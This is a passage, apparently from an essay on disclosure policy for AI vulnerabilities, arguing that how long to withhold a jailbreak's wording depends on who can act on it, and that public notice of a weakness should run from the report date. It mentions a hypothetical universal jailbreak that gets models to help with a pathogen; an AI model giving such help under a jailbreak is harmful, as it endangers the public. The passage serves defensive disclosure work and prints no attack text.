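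How long to withhold the wording should depend on who can act on the information. In case C, every agency with a similar assistant can protect itself within days, so early publication of the weakness does more good than harm. If a universal jailbreak gets models to help with a pathogen, the public can do almost nothing with the wording except misuse it, so there is a good case for never publishing it, though other developers should still receive it. In both situations, the deadline for telling the public that the weakness exists should run from the day the developer receives the report, because a complete repair might never come.
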